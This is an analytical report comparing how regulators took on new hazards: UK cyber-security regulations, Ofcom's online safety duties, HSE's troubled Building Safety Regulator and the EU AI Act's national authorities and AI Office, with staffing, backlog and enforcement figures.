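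The authorities received 13 reports of incidents in 2019 and 12 in 2020, though the government had expected about 39 a year. Some of these incidents may not have been cyber attacks. At that rate, the average organisation would report an incident about once in 50 years. But in a survey commissioned by a security company, 86% of organisations that run critical infrastructure had detected an attack in the previous year. Operators also told the NCSC informally about many more incidents than they reported to the authorities.

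The main obstacle to reporting was the legal definition of an incident. An operator had to report an attack only if it disrupted the service, so a power company did not have to report an intruder who had gained control of its network but had not yet switched anything off. The reporting thresholds were another obstacle. Seven of the nine authorities that gave a view said they were too high, although for essential services the authorities had set the thresholds themselves and could lower them without new legislation. Some organisations may also have feared that a report would lead to a fine.

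The regulations allow fines of up to £17 million, but by the time of the 2022 review no authority had imposed one, and only two confirmed taking any enforcement action. The government had designed the system to be cooperative, with penalties as a last resort, so a lack of fines does not by itself show that the system was failing. But the authorities also described cases in which enforcement was justified and nobody acted, which they attributed to unclear legal grounds. Small teams may also have been reluctant to start a legal dispute with a company whose cooperation they needed. Most authorities named closer relationships with firms as one of the regulations' main benefits.

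The authorities assessed operators at different intervals, so nobody had a reliable picture of cyber security across the country, and companies that worked in several sectors faced different demands. The authorities wanted clearer direction from the culture department, and the review agreed that the department should provide it. However, the department's guidance was not binding, and the department did not control the authorities' budgets. It could only promise to try to persuade other ministries to pay for the work.

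### The bill to repair the system

The government introduced a bill to amend the regulations on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill keeps the sector authorities but changes much of the framework around them.

The bill will bring more organisations under the regulations, including medium and large companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and suppliers so important that an attack on them could disrupt the economy. It also adds larger data centres, generally those with computing equipment rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the centre only for its own needs. Ofcom will regulate the data centres, as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains.

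The rules on reporting also become stricter. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and firms will no longer be required to report only those attacks that have already disrupted the service. The maximum fine rises to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill also lets authorities recover more of their costs from the firms they regulate and lets ministers set common priorities for the authorities. These two changes address the weaknesses in funding and coordination that the 2022 review found, although money from fees will not increase the supply of specialists.

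The Commons passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords (MLex, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026). It has since reached report stage there, one of the last stages before it becomes law. The government has kept adding to it. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers. In October ministers tabled an amendment to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). They are also considering whether organisations should report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026), while the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, a government research body, study how to respond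 to incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

Some peers want to replace the division of authority. Lord Birt has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend regulating new sectors as threats change. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that he thinks the present system is too fragmented and leaves out too much of the economy. The government has rejected the idea. A single office could set one standard and offer specialists a proper career, but it would have to build its own knowledge of power grids and hospitals or keep relying on the existing authorities. The coordinating department has been less stable than those authorities. Responsibility for the policy moved from the culture department to a new science department in 2023, then back to the culture department in 2026 after the government abolished the new one.

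The adviser, the NCSC, still seems to have much better information than the authorities had in the early years. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* records that it received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year covered by its November 2026 review, 80 of them nationally significant. These reports come from the whole economy, so they are not comparable with the dozen made each year under the regulations. But they suggest that many organisations will readily report an attack to a body that can help them and cannot fine them.

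### Ofcom's preparation for online safety

The government proposed a regulator for online harm in April 2019 but left open whether it would be a new body. In February 2020 ministers said they were inclined to choose Ofcom, and they confirmed the choice that December. The Online Safety Act did not become law until October 2023, so Ofcom had almost three years' notice.

Ofcom already regulated broadcasters and telephone companies. It had experience of judging harmful content, investigating complaints, consulting on rules and defending its decisions in court, and had spent years researching how adults and children use the internet. But it had little direct knowledge of how social media companies design their products, how their algorithms choose what people see, or how criminals use their platforms to exchange images of abuse. No other existing regulator was better suited to the role, and ministers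 thought that a new one would take longer to set up.

In November 2020 Ofcom began regulating the video-sharing platforms established in Britain, about 20 in all, including TikTok and OnlyFans. The rules were narrower than those of the later Act, but they gave its staff some early practice in formally questioning companies and seeing how they answered. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate information about its parental controls. A regulator that depends on companies for data has good reason to punish inaccurate answers, even if nobody can show that they caused harm.

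The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined Ofcom's preparations in July 2023 and concluded that it had made a good start. Ofcom had begun hiring before it had the main powers, and had to raise its staffing plans as Parliament added to the bill. By the end of that year Ofcom had nearly 350 people working on online safety, including some who had held senior jobs at large technology companies. Such recruits bring knowledge that is hard to get otherwise, but they may also bring the industry's view of what is practical.

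The auditors reported that Ofcom had spent £56 million on this work by March 2023 and expected the total to reach £169 million by March 2025. Ofcom could not yet charge the online companies, so the government let it keep some of the money it collected from radio spectrum licences. Fees on the largest online companies are supposed to pay for the work eventually.

The auditors were more worried about data. The Act might cover more than 100,000 services, many of them small or based abroad, and Ofcom knew little about most of them. It could assign staff to the largest platforms but would need automated methods to monitor the rest, and it had not fully worked out how these would operate. The auditors also wanted Ofcom and the government to collect evidence early so they could later tell whether the Act had made people safer. The 2018 cyber regulations had started without this baseline, and neither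 review could show whether they had reduced the number of attacks.

### Ofcom's enforcement and its critics

Even after the Act passed, most duties could not take effect until Ofcom had written codes of practice, consulted on them and submitted them to Parliament. Companies had to start protecting users from illegal content on 17 March 2025, and children from other harmful content on 25 July. More than four years therefore passed between the government's final choice of Ofcom and the date Ofcom could first enforce the main duties.

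After that Ofcom moved faster than the cyber authorities had. By mid-October 2025 it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps. It issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000, to 4chan, an American message board that had ignored its requests for information. In December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for not checking users' ages properly. Some sites responded to investigations by blocking British visitors, and some file-sharing services began to screen for known images of child abuse. In January 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X after people used the platform's AI chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children.

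The early fines fell mostly on small or obscure companies. A company with no staff or property in Britain can refuse to pay, and 4chan went to an American court to challenge Ofcom's authority over it. Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block a service, but this takes time and many users can get around the block.

Campaigners, including bereaved parents, say Ofcom is too slow and too cautious. They particularly criticise its handling of a forum that encourages suicide, which it began investigating in April 2025. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told Ofcom she was disappointed by delays to the extra duties for the largest platforms, after it had postponed its register of those platforms to July 2026.

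Ofcom replied that some of the delay was beyond its control. The foundation behind Wikipedia had gone to court over the rules that decide which platforms have extra duties, and the Act required lengthy consultation. Ofcom also pointed to changes that companies had already made. Its reply is reasonable about the legal steps, since a regulator that skipped them would probably lose in court, as the US Department of Agriculture did over its rule on engineered crops. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about caution, because Ofcom decided for itself how strict its codes would be.

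### How far the two choices are comparable

Ofcom gained from its long lead time, which it used to hire specialists, question companies and draft rules before the main duties applied. The government consulted on the cyber regulations only nine months before they took effect, and two years later some authorities were still working out which operators the regulations covered. However, Ofcom's extra time came from unplanned delays in Parliament, and during those years users had little of the protection ministers had promised.

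Money may have mattered as much as time. Ofcom allows an unusually direct comparison because it was responsible for both hazards. It reported spending about £91,000 a year on the cyber security of digital infrastructure, while spending tens of millions of pounds preparing for online safety. The cyber duty was much smaller, since it covered only a few organisations, such as those that run internet exchanges and domain names, and separate laws dealt with telephone networks. But the same body under the same management can evidently build a large specialist staff for one new hazard and a tiny one for another. What it builds seems to depend heavily on how much money and political attention come with the duty.

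Ofcom can regulate more consistently than the twelve cyber authorities because it has one set of codes and one enforcement policy. The cyber authorities differed in how often they assessed operators and how much they spent on assessments, and the department that coordinated them could not make them agree. However, a single regulator's mistakes and delays affect everyone. If Ofcom writes a weak code, no other authority has a stronger one to compare it with.

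The hazards differ in several ways, so it is unsafe to conclude that one authority is generally better than many. An electricity company is a victim of a cyber attack, so it already has some reason to protect itself, although its customers may suffer most of the harm. A social media company may earn money from the features that harm its users, so a cooperative approach is less likely to work. Cyber security also depends on equipment that varies greatly between a hospital and a railway, while many online services share features such as messaging and recommendations.

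Social media also had no established sector regulators among which the government could have divided the work, and online harm had no adviser comparable to the NCSC. Parents and journalists can see much online harm for themselves and demand that Ofcom act, but an authority that neglects weak defences at a power company faces much less pressure to improve. The public seldom learns about such weaknesses, partly because publishing them would help attackers.

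## Tall buildings: a duty given to the general regulator and then removed

In October 2023 HSE took over the approval of new tall residential buildings in England. The government removed the duty in January 2026, after long delays to both new homes and repairs to dangerous ones. Tall buildings were an old technology that local inspectors had checked for generations, but the new law required developers to prove much more before work began, and few officials anywhere had experience of assessing that proof. The applications also far outnumbered the safety cases HSE had received from offshore companies.

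### Why ministers put the regulator inside HSE

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE until 2016, to review the rules. At the time, councils and private firms shared the work of building control, which is checking designs and construction against the building regulations. Developers could often choose who checked their work. The public inquiry into the fire found that this gave inspectors a commercial reason not to be too strict, as Baroness Taylor of Bolton recalled in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026).

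Hackitt's 2018 report proposed a joint authority of council inspectors, fire services and HSE, similar to the one for chemical plants. Ministers preferred a single Building Safety Regulator, and in January 2020 they announced that HSE would house it, citing HSE's record of working with industry and other regulators. HSE had experience with chemical plants and oil platforms, so it was reasonable to expect that it could also judge an owner's argument that a building was safe. Parliament created the regulator in the Building Safety Act 2022.

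The strictest rules apply to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, and HSE had relevant experience for some of the work on them. Owners of about 13,000 occupied buildings had to register them and prepare safety cases, which the regulator would examine over five years. HSE also advised councils on fire safety when developers applied for planning permission, much as it had long advised them on building near chemical plants. It met its deadlines almost every time. Over four years, the share of plans it criticised or rejected fell from about 57% to 17%.

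Building control, however, was new to HSE. Philip White, who led the regulator inside HSE, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that his staff had started with "a blank piece of paper".

### What happened to an application

The law sets three checks, known as gateways. The first is the planning stage, the second comes before construction starts, and the third comes before anyone moves in. Most of the trouble was at the second. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) from White and his deputy director of operations, Chris Griffin-McTiernan, explains how it worked:

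1. The developer submitted a design, with documents that included a fire strategy, a procedure for controlling later changes, and a declaration of competence.
2. Officials checked that the required documents were there, without judging their quality. About 40% of applications failed this check. One applicant had written only that the building complied with the regulations and that officials needed to know nothing else.
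3. A member of the regulator's staff assembled a team with a building inspector, a fire specialist and often a structural engineer. HSE had to borrow most of these people from councils, fire services and private firms, and putting a team together took about six weeks.
4. The team assessed the design against the building regulations. It usually had to ask the developer for more information, often several times.
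5. The regulator approved or rejected the application. About another 30% failed at this point.

The regulator had a statutory limit of 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one. Assembling a team therefore used up half or three quarters of the time before anybody examined the design. An initial assessment took about 40 hours of work, but the regulator sometimes waited more than eight weeks for it because the specialists had other work for their own employers. Councils have a legal duty to assist, explained in the Building Safety Regulator's *Provision of assistance from local authorities in BSR multi-disciplinary teams* (2025), but the duty did not let the regulator set their inspectors' schedules.

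HSE chose this design to bring local inspectors and firefighters into the new system and have them learn about the buildings in their area. It also limited contact between developers and specialists, because the Grenfell inquiry had criticised building inspectors for behaving like consultants to the firms they checked. In practice, a developer with a technical question had to ask the team leader, who had to track down an inspector in another organisation.

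### How the backlog grew

Some officials expected to miss the deadline before they had received any applications. Lord John of Southwark told the Lords that the regulator's representatives had said so at a local government conference in July 2023. The regulator's staffing plans assumed fewer and better applications than it received, and more spare capacity in councils than they had. In early 2024 two private building control providers stopped offering the service, and about 50 of their projects passed to HSE by law. HSE received none of the earlier inspectors' records and had to start again, even though some of the buildings were already finished.

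By the autumn of 2024 the simple check of documents was taking 16 or 17 weeks, and the regulator was making about 50 decisions a month. It had decided that summer to hire many more staff, but recruitment took six months, and new staff took another three to have much effect on output. Its funding model made things worse by leaving little time for training. The regulator charges applicants for the time it spends on their cases, and its business plan assumed that operational staff would spend 79% of their time on chargeable work. The government later agreed to reduce that share to 60%.

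Ministers and the regulator's new leaders gave the worst figures in October 2025, in further evidence to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee. The median time to a decision at the second gateway was 43 weeks, and 48 in London. The regulator also had a backlog of 91 old applications for new buildings, which its chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, said covered 33,000 homes. Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes* (2025) put the number at about 21,000.

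The delays also affected safety, since people in buildings with dangerous cladding had to wait for permission to replace it. The limit at the third gateway is eight weeks, but Tuahene (2026), in *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog*, reports that 55 of the 158 applications made there in 2025 took more than three months, and that the delays had left 5,594 completed homes unoccupied.

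### The changes of June 2025 and the move out of HSE

On 30 June 2025 the housing ministry announced new leaders for the regulator, a faster process for new buildings, and a plan to move the regulator out of HSE. Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, was to chair the regulator. From 4 August new-build applications went to a central "innovation unit" with its own inspectors and engineers. The regulator also began sending batches of other applications to large engineering firms, but kept the final decision.

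The Lords committee published its report on 11 December, after receiving 147 written submissions and hearing 21 witnesses (FPA, *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*). The committee called the delays "unacceptable". It welcomed closer scrutiny of designs but thought the regulator had overcorrected by asking for so much detail before construction. It also wanted small jobs, such as renovations inside a single flat, to have a simpler process or none. The report came too late to influence the Commons, which had dealt with the transfer regulations in 12 minutes the day before (Hansard, 2025).

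The regulator became a separate body under the housing ministry on 27 January 2026. Ministers said this would give it a single focus and make it more accountable to them and to Parliament. Roe pointed out that it had been just one item on the agenda of HSE's board and would now have its own board. The move was also a step towards a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. Hackitt supported the move. She told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in July 2025 that people had always expected a review after five years and a possible move out of HSE.

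### Was HSE the wrong host?

The regulator's recovery began while it was still part of HSE, which counts against the view that HSE was the problem. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026) reports just over 200 decisions in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 700 in the last. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026) shows that the backlog of 91 older new-build cases had fallen to 29 by 20 January, a week before the transfer. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026) puts the backlog at three by late February, but notes that the regulator had moved 18 cases into a new "complex" category.

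HSE's defenders could also point to the timing of the increase in decisions. The regulator made 209 decisions in August 2025, when the new leaders had only just arrived and the innovation unit was in its first month. Griffin-McTiernan attributed the increase to recruitment HSE had begun a year earlier. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2025) implies an average of about 190 a month in October and November, before a jump to 347 in December. If these figures count the same things, much of the increase came from the old management's decision to recruit.

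However, HSE's managers and the ministry had also chosen the system of borrowed teams that wasted so much time. They recognised by early 2024 that their assumptions were wrong, but did not launch a central unit for new buildings until August 2025. A board with only this job might have acted sooner. White denied that HSE's culture had worsened relations with the building industry, and pointed to HSE's long history of working with construction firms. The figures cannot settle that point, but they suggest that the regulator could have changed its methods and leaders without leaving HSE.

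### Specialists, guidance and poor applications

Specialists were scarce. Only the most senior class of inspector could handle complex applications, and Roe estimated that the country had about 450 available. But the number of decisions more than tripled in a year, and the number of qualified inspectors cannot have grown nearly as fast, so much of the delay must have come from how the regulator used them. An inspector who works for the regulator can start a 40-hour assessment at once, while a borrowed one may leave it in a queue for weeks.

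The shortage still limits what the regulator can do, because specialists who work on one type of application are not available for another. The new unit dealt with new buildings first. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The table leaves out hospital projects.

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time | Cases still open |
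|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 183 |
| Replacing cladding and other external repairs | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 1,116 |

The median decision on a new building now takes less than half as long as it did in October 2025, but still well over the legal limit. The median decision on repairs takes four times as long as the law allows, partly because the regulator has been finishing very old cases. Repair applications submitted in 2026 have taken 22 to 26 weeks. In March 2026 the government announced £70 million to train more inspectors and fire engineers, which will take years to have its full effect. Hiring inspectors from councils would be quicker, but would leave councils with fewer people to check the great majority of buildings, which are not tall enough to fall under the regulator.

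Developers blamed unclear guidance, and Roe largely agreed. The regulator and the industry wrote new guidance together, and officials began to meet developers regularly. The regulator was approving about 30% of applications when Roe first appeared before the committee, and it approved 92% in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The same industry submitted the applications in both periods, so many of the earlier failures were probably avoidable.

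But the approval rate leaves out applications that never reached a decision. FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry, pointed this out about the figures for May to July 2026. The last column below shows the regulator's approvals as a share of all decisions plus invalid and withdrawn applications.

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Invalid or withdrawn | Approved, as a share of all these applications |
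|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 15 | 68% |
| External repairs | 110 | 85% | 19 | about 72% |
| Internal refurbishment | 166 | 77% | 257 | 30% |
| Hospitals | 19 | 84% | 9 | 57% |
| Total | 340 | 82% | 300 | 44% |

On this measure the improvement looks much smaller. Griffin-McTiernan's figures for 2025 imply that between 30% and 42% of applications succeeded, depending on whether the second group of rejections was a share of all applications or only of those that passed the first check. The comparison is rough, partly because some applicants withdraw for reasons of their own. Most of the failed applications were for refurbishment. A large developer applies often and can learn from a rejection, but the owner of a flat may apply only once.

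Poor applications were therefore also part of the problem, and some of their faults had little to do with guidance. In several cases the developer's own computer model showed a ventilation system pumping smoke into the fire exits. Other designs lacked calculations showing that the building would not collapse. The regulator says good applications move about 50% faster, and one complete application for repairs got through in just under nine weeks under the old system. That was still slightly over the limit, so better applications alone would not have solved the problem.

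White also argued that the regulator could have met its deadlines more often by rejecting weak applications immediately. Instead it kept asking for missing information, because a rejection would have left residents with dangerous cladding for longer. For that reason, the median time alone is a poor measure of performance. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, was more critical, saying that a regulator should not get used to missing its targets and that the government should have reviewed this one within a year of its launch.

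### A safety regulator under the housing ministry

The deadline itself may have been unrealistic for the largest projects. Roe told the Lords in June 2026 that a single block might get a decision in close to 12 weeks, but that big developments needed longer and the industry cared more about certainty than speed. The regulator now aims for 18 weeks, although the legal limit has not changed. A rush of applications before a new levy took effect on 1 October 2026 will make even that target harder to meet. Developers submitted 64 applications for new buildings in September, up from 17 in July.

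The transfer has also created a possible conflict between safety and housebuilding. The ministry that sponsors the regulator has a target of 1.5 million new homes, and Roe describes his organisation as an "enabling regulator". Members of the Lords committee asked whether being closer to ministers would weaken the regulator's independence. The minister, Samantha Dixon, replied that the 2022 Act protects its decisions. This is true of individual applications, but it does not address Owen's objection about offshore inspectors, which concerned pressure from their employer's priorities rather than direct orders.

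Roe says that approvals have risen because designs have improved, and that the regulator has not "gone soft". The published figures fit his account, but they would look much the same if assessors had become more lenient. Better evidence should come from the third and final gateway, where inspectors can compare the finished building with the approved design, but by November 2026 no new building that had passed the second gateway had reached it.

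## The European AI Act: national authorities and a central AI Office

HSE had to borrow its specialists in tall buildings from councils and fire services that also needed them. The European Union risked a similar shortage on a larger scale in 2024, when its AI Act required 27 governments to name authorities for a technology that few of their officials had tested. These national authorities oversee most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It does this through its AI Office.

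The same product can involve both levels. Suppose a Spanish company sells software that ranks job applicants using one of OpenAI's models. A Spanish authority oversees the software, while the AI Office checks whether OpenAI has met its duties for the model. If OpenAI sold the ranking software itself, the AI Office would oversee both.

### Why the Commission oversees the models

The Act's preamble justifies the central role as the best use of expertise at EU level. A model is much the same wherever people use it, unlike chemical plants, which each stand in one country and differ from one another. If 27 national authorities each had to evaluate the same model, they would compete for the same few specialists and could reach different conclusions. Experience with the EU's data protection law was also a warning against relying on national authorities. That law usually gives the leading role to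 the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, and critics blamed the Irish authority for slow enforcement against them.

The Act borrows a device from chemical safety to find the most dangerous models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this figure as six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each fragment of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion fragments would need

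6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations, which is over the threshold. The company can do this sum itself and must notify the Commission within two weeks. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as tonnage was for chemicals, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must also address. They include chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If the AI Office suspects that a provider has failed in these duties, it can go through several steps:

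1. It asks the company for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give them access.
3. It can ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

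### What the Act requires of national authorities

Each country must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale or in use and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. Each country must also have at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the testing organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. One of the market surveillance authorities acts as the country's contact point.

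Article 70 specifies in unusual detail what an authority's staff must know. Each authority must have enough permanently available staff who together understand AI technology, data and computing, data protection, cyber security, fundamental rights, risks to health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws. Governments must reassess these needs every year. But the Act sets no minimum staff number or budget, so each government largely decides what is enough.

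Governments also had to report on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025 and must do so every two years (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a committee of national representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations. This is better than the arrangement for Britain's cyber authorities, whose costs became known only through a review. It is still a weak check, because the next reports are not due until August 2027 and a recommendation does not oblige a finance ministry to pay for anything.

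### Five national choices

Governments could choose an existing body, create a new one or divide the work. The table shows what five of them chose or planned. It leaves out most of the specialised bodies for areas such as finance.

| Country | Main bodies | What they already knew | What they had to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Telecoms, energy, post and railways; taking faulty radio equipment off the market | AI testing; discrimination and other harms to individual rights |
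| Spain | A new AI supervision agency | AI policy, which was its whole purpose | Inspectors, procedures and a record of enforcement |
| Italy | Agency for Digital Italy; National Cybersecurity Agency | Public digital services; cyber attacks and defences | Judging bias and safety in products |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, including the central bank and the medicines regulator | The firms and products in each sector | AI expertise in every body; a way to coordinate them |
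| Netherlands | Data Protection Authority; Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | Misuse of personal data; networks and equipment | AI testing; the working practices of many sectors |

The data protection authority was the main rival in Germany and Italy. German data protection commissioners argued that they should oversee AI because much of it uses personal data. The German government preferred the Federal Network Agency, which had experience removing products from the market and could give companies a single contact. The government planned a separate independent chamber inside the agency for sensitive uses such as policing.

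Italy's data protection authority probably had the most relevant experience, since it had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but a law of September 2025 gave the main roles to two agencies that answer to the government. This is awkward because the Act requires authorities to work independently and impartially, and public bodies are among the users they must supervise. However, one of them, the cybersecurity agency, already has staff who can examine software, and many regulators lack such staff.

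Spain approved the statute of its new agency in August 2023, before the Act was final, and the agency began work in 2024. The early start gave it time to recruit. The government also ran a trial in which companies applied the future rules for high-risk systems to their own products, so officials could learn from real cases before they had to enforce the rules. A dedicated agency still depends on other bodies for knowledge of hospitals, banks and schools.

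Ireland chose to divide oversight among 15 bodies, much as Britain divided cyber security among twelve authorities. A medicines regulator knows what happens when a diagnostic device fails, but it may only have the money for one or two people who understand the AI inside it. The Irish government therefore planned a central AI office to coordinate the 15 bodies and give them technical help. The Dutch plan also relies on sector bodies, and two central authorities support them. One of these, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, had investigated the tax office's discriminatory use of nationality data in a scandal over childcare benefits, and had run a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms since 2023. Of the bodies in the table, it probably had the most direct knowledge of how automated decisions can harm people.

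As with chemical plants under the Seveso Directive, these choices seem to reflect which bodies each country already had more than any agreed view of the hazard. It is too early to compare the results, because the rules that will give the authorities most of their work do not apply yet.

### The missed deadline

Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Ευρώπη* (2026), reported that 16 of the 27 had still not fully done so in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority, and ten other governments had made only a provisional choice that still needed formal approval. The remaining 11 had completed their designations, but fewer may have an authority that can do the work, since a government can name a body without giving it any specialists.

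The delay already matters because national authorities are supposed to enforce most of the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025 and cover practices such as manipulative systems and some kinds of facial recognition. In September 2025, 31 digital rights groups complained to the Commission about the missed deadline. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that the groups drew attention to a Hungarian law that let police use facial recognition at Pride events, and that legal experts consider this use illegal under the Act. A government that may be breaking a rule has little reason to hurry to appoint someone to enforce it.

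Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the country's delay in setting up AI supervision on the EU, which changed its AI legislation while countries were preparing to apply it. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that she expects decisions early in the next parliament's term and would prefer a central EU authority. Her preference makes sense for a country of 1.4 million people, which would otherwise need the same range of experts as Germany.

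The Commission can take a government to court for failing to apply EU law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the countries that are late. A court case could force a government to name an authority, but proving that an authority has too few engineers would be much harder.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

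In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

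Legislators had a practical reason for the postponement, since a company cannot easily prove that it complies if nobody has written the standards or approved the organisations that test its product. But governments had caused part of the delay, and the postponement removed some of the pressure on them. Whether the extra time helps depends on how authorities use it. Ofcom hired and trained people during its long wait for online safety powers, but an authority that has not yet been set up cannot do the same.

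The amendments also moved work from national capitals to Brussels. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on the model of another company in the same group. ChatGPT is an obvious example.
- Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one. The Commission already regulates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

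The change was meant to make oversight coherent. If the AI Office examined a model while a national authority examined the same company's chatbot built on it, both would need much the same information and might give the company conflicting orders. National authorities still oversee some systems built on a company's own model, where sector expertise matters more. These include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and most systems that banks, police forces and courts provide. For machinery, legislators went further and moved the detailed AI requirements into the existing law on machine safety.

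A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office oversees can ask the office to act. Within four months, the office must agree or give its reasons for refusing. On Freeman and Rossi's scale of relations between agencies, this is a duty to respond but not a veto, so a national authority can embarrass the AI Office but cannot force it to act.

For these systems, the AI Office received powers similar to those of an established inspectorate. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain its system. It can also recover the costs of its work from a company that has broken the rules. Its powers of entry do not extend to laboratories in California, where much of the work on frontier models takes place. They also apply only to AI systems, so the office has to oversee the models themselves through documents, answers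 to its questions and access to the models.

### The AI Office's staff and advisers

The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 inside its department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, so the office is not a separate agency, and the Commission decides on the fines it prepares. The office also supports European AI research and encourages companies to use AI. This work may conflict with enforcement, but the conflict differs from the one in Britain's old energy ministry because most of the companies with the most advanced models are American, and the EU has less interest in their growth.

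In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to an official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, so about half of the office worked directly on the Act's requirements. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts in the 2027 budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

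These numbers look small beside the nearly 350 people whom Ofcom had working on online safety before most of its duties applied, or the 226 in HSE's offshore division after its first year. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ofcom oversees a vast number of services, while only a few companies develop the most capable models. The number of staff who can design a test of a model or find the flaw in a company's own test matters more than the total. The office hired many of its first technology specialists as contract staff, and AI companies can pay such people several times as much. The 2026 amendments call for a sufficient number of permanent staff with deep technical knowledge. They also promise the office "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so no particular sum is guaranteed.

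The office has tried to fill the gap with outside help, as HSE did when it paid the Atomic Energy Authority to help assess chemical plants. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing models for risks such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what companies report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the summer of 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, a post the Commission had planned two years earlier.

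The AI Office's main source of independent advice is a scientific panel of 60 experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment in June 2026, for two-year terms. They advise on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and national authorities can also ask for their help, possibly for a fee. The panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. The office may then investigate but does not have to. An alert would still be difficult to ignore, because if the model then caused harm, officials would have to explain why they had done nothing.

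People inside the companies may know more than any outside expert. The AI Office runs a channel where they can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes this channel and two others. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. Members of the public can complain about AI systems, but not about breaches of the duties on models.

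### The first four months of enforcement

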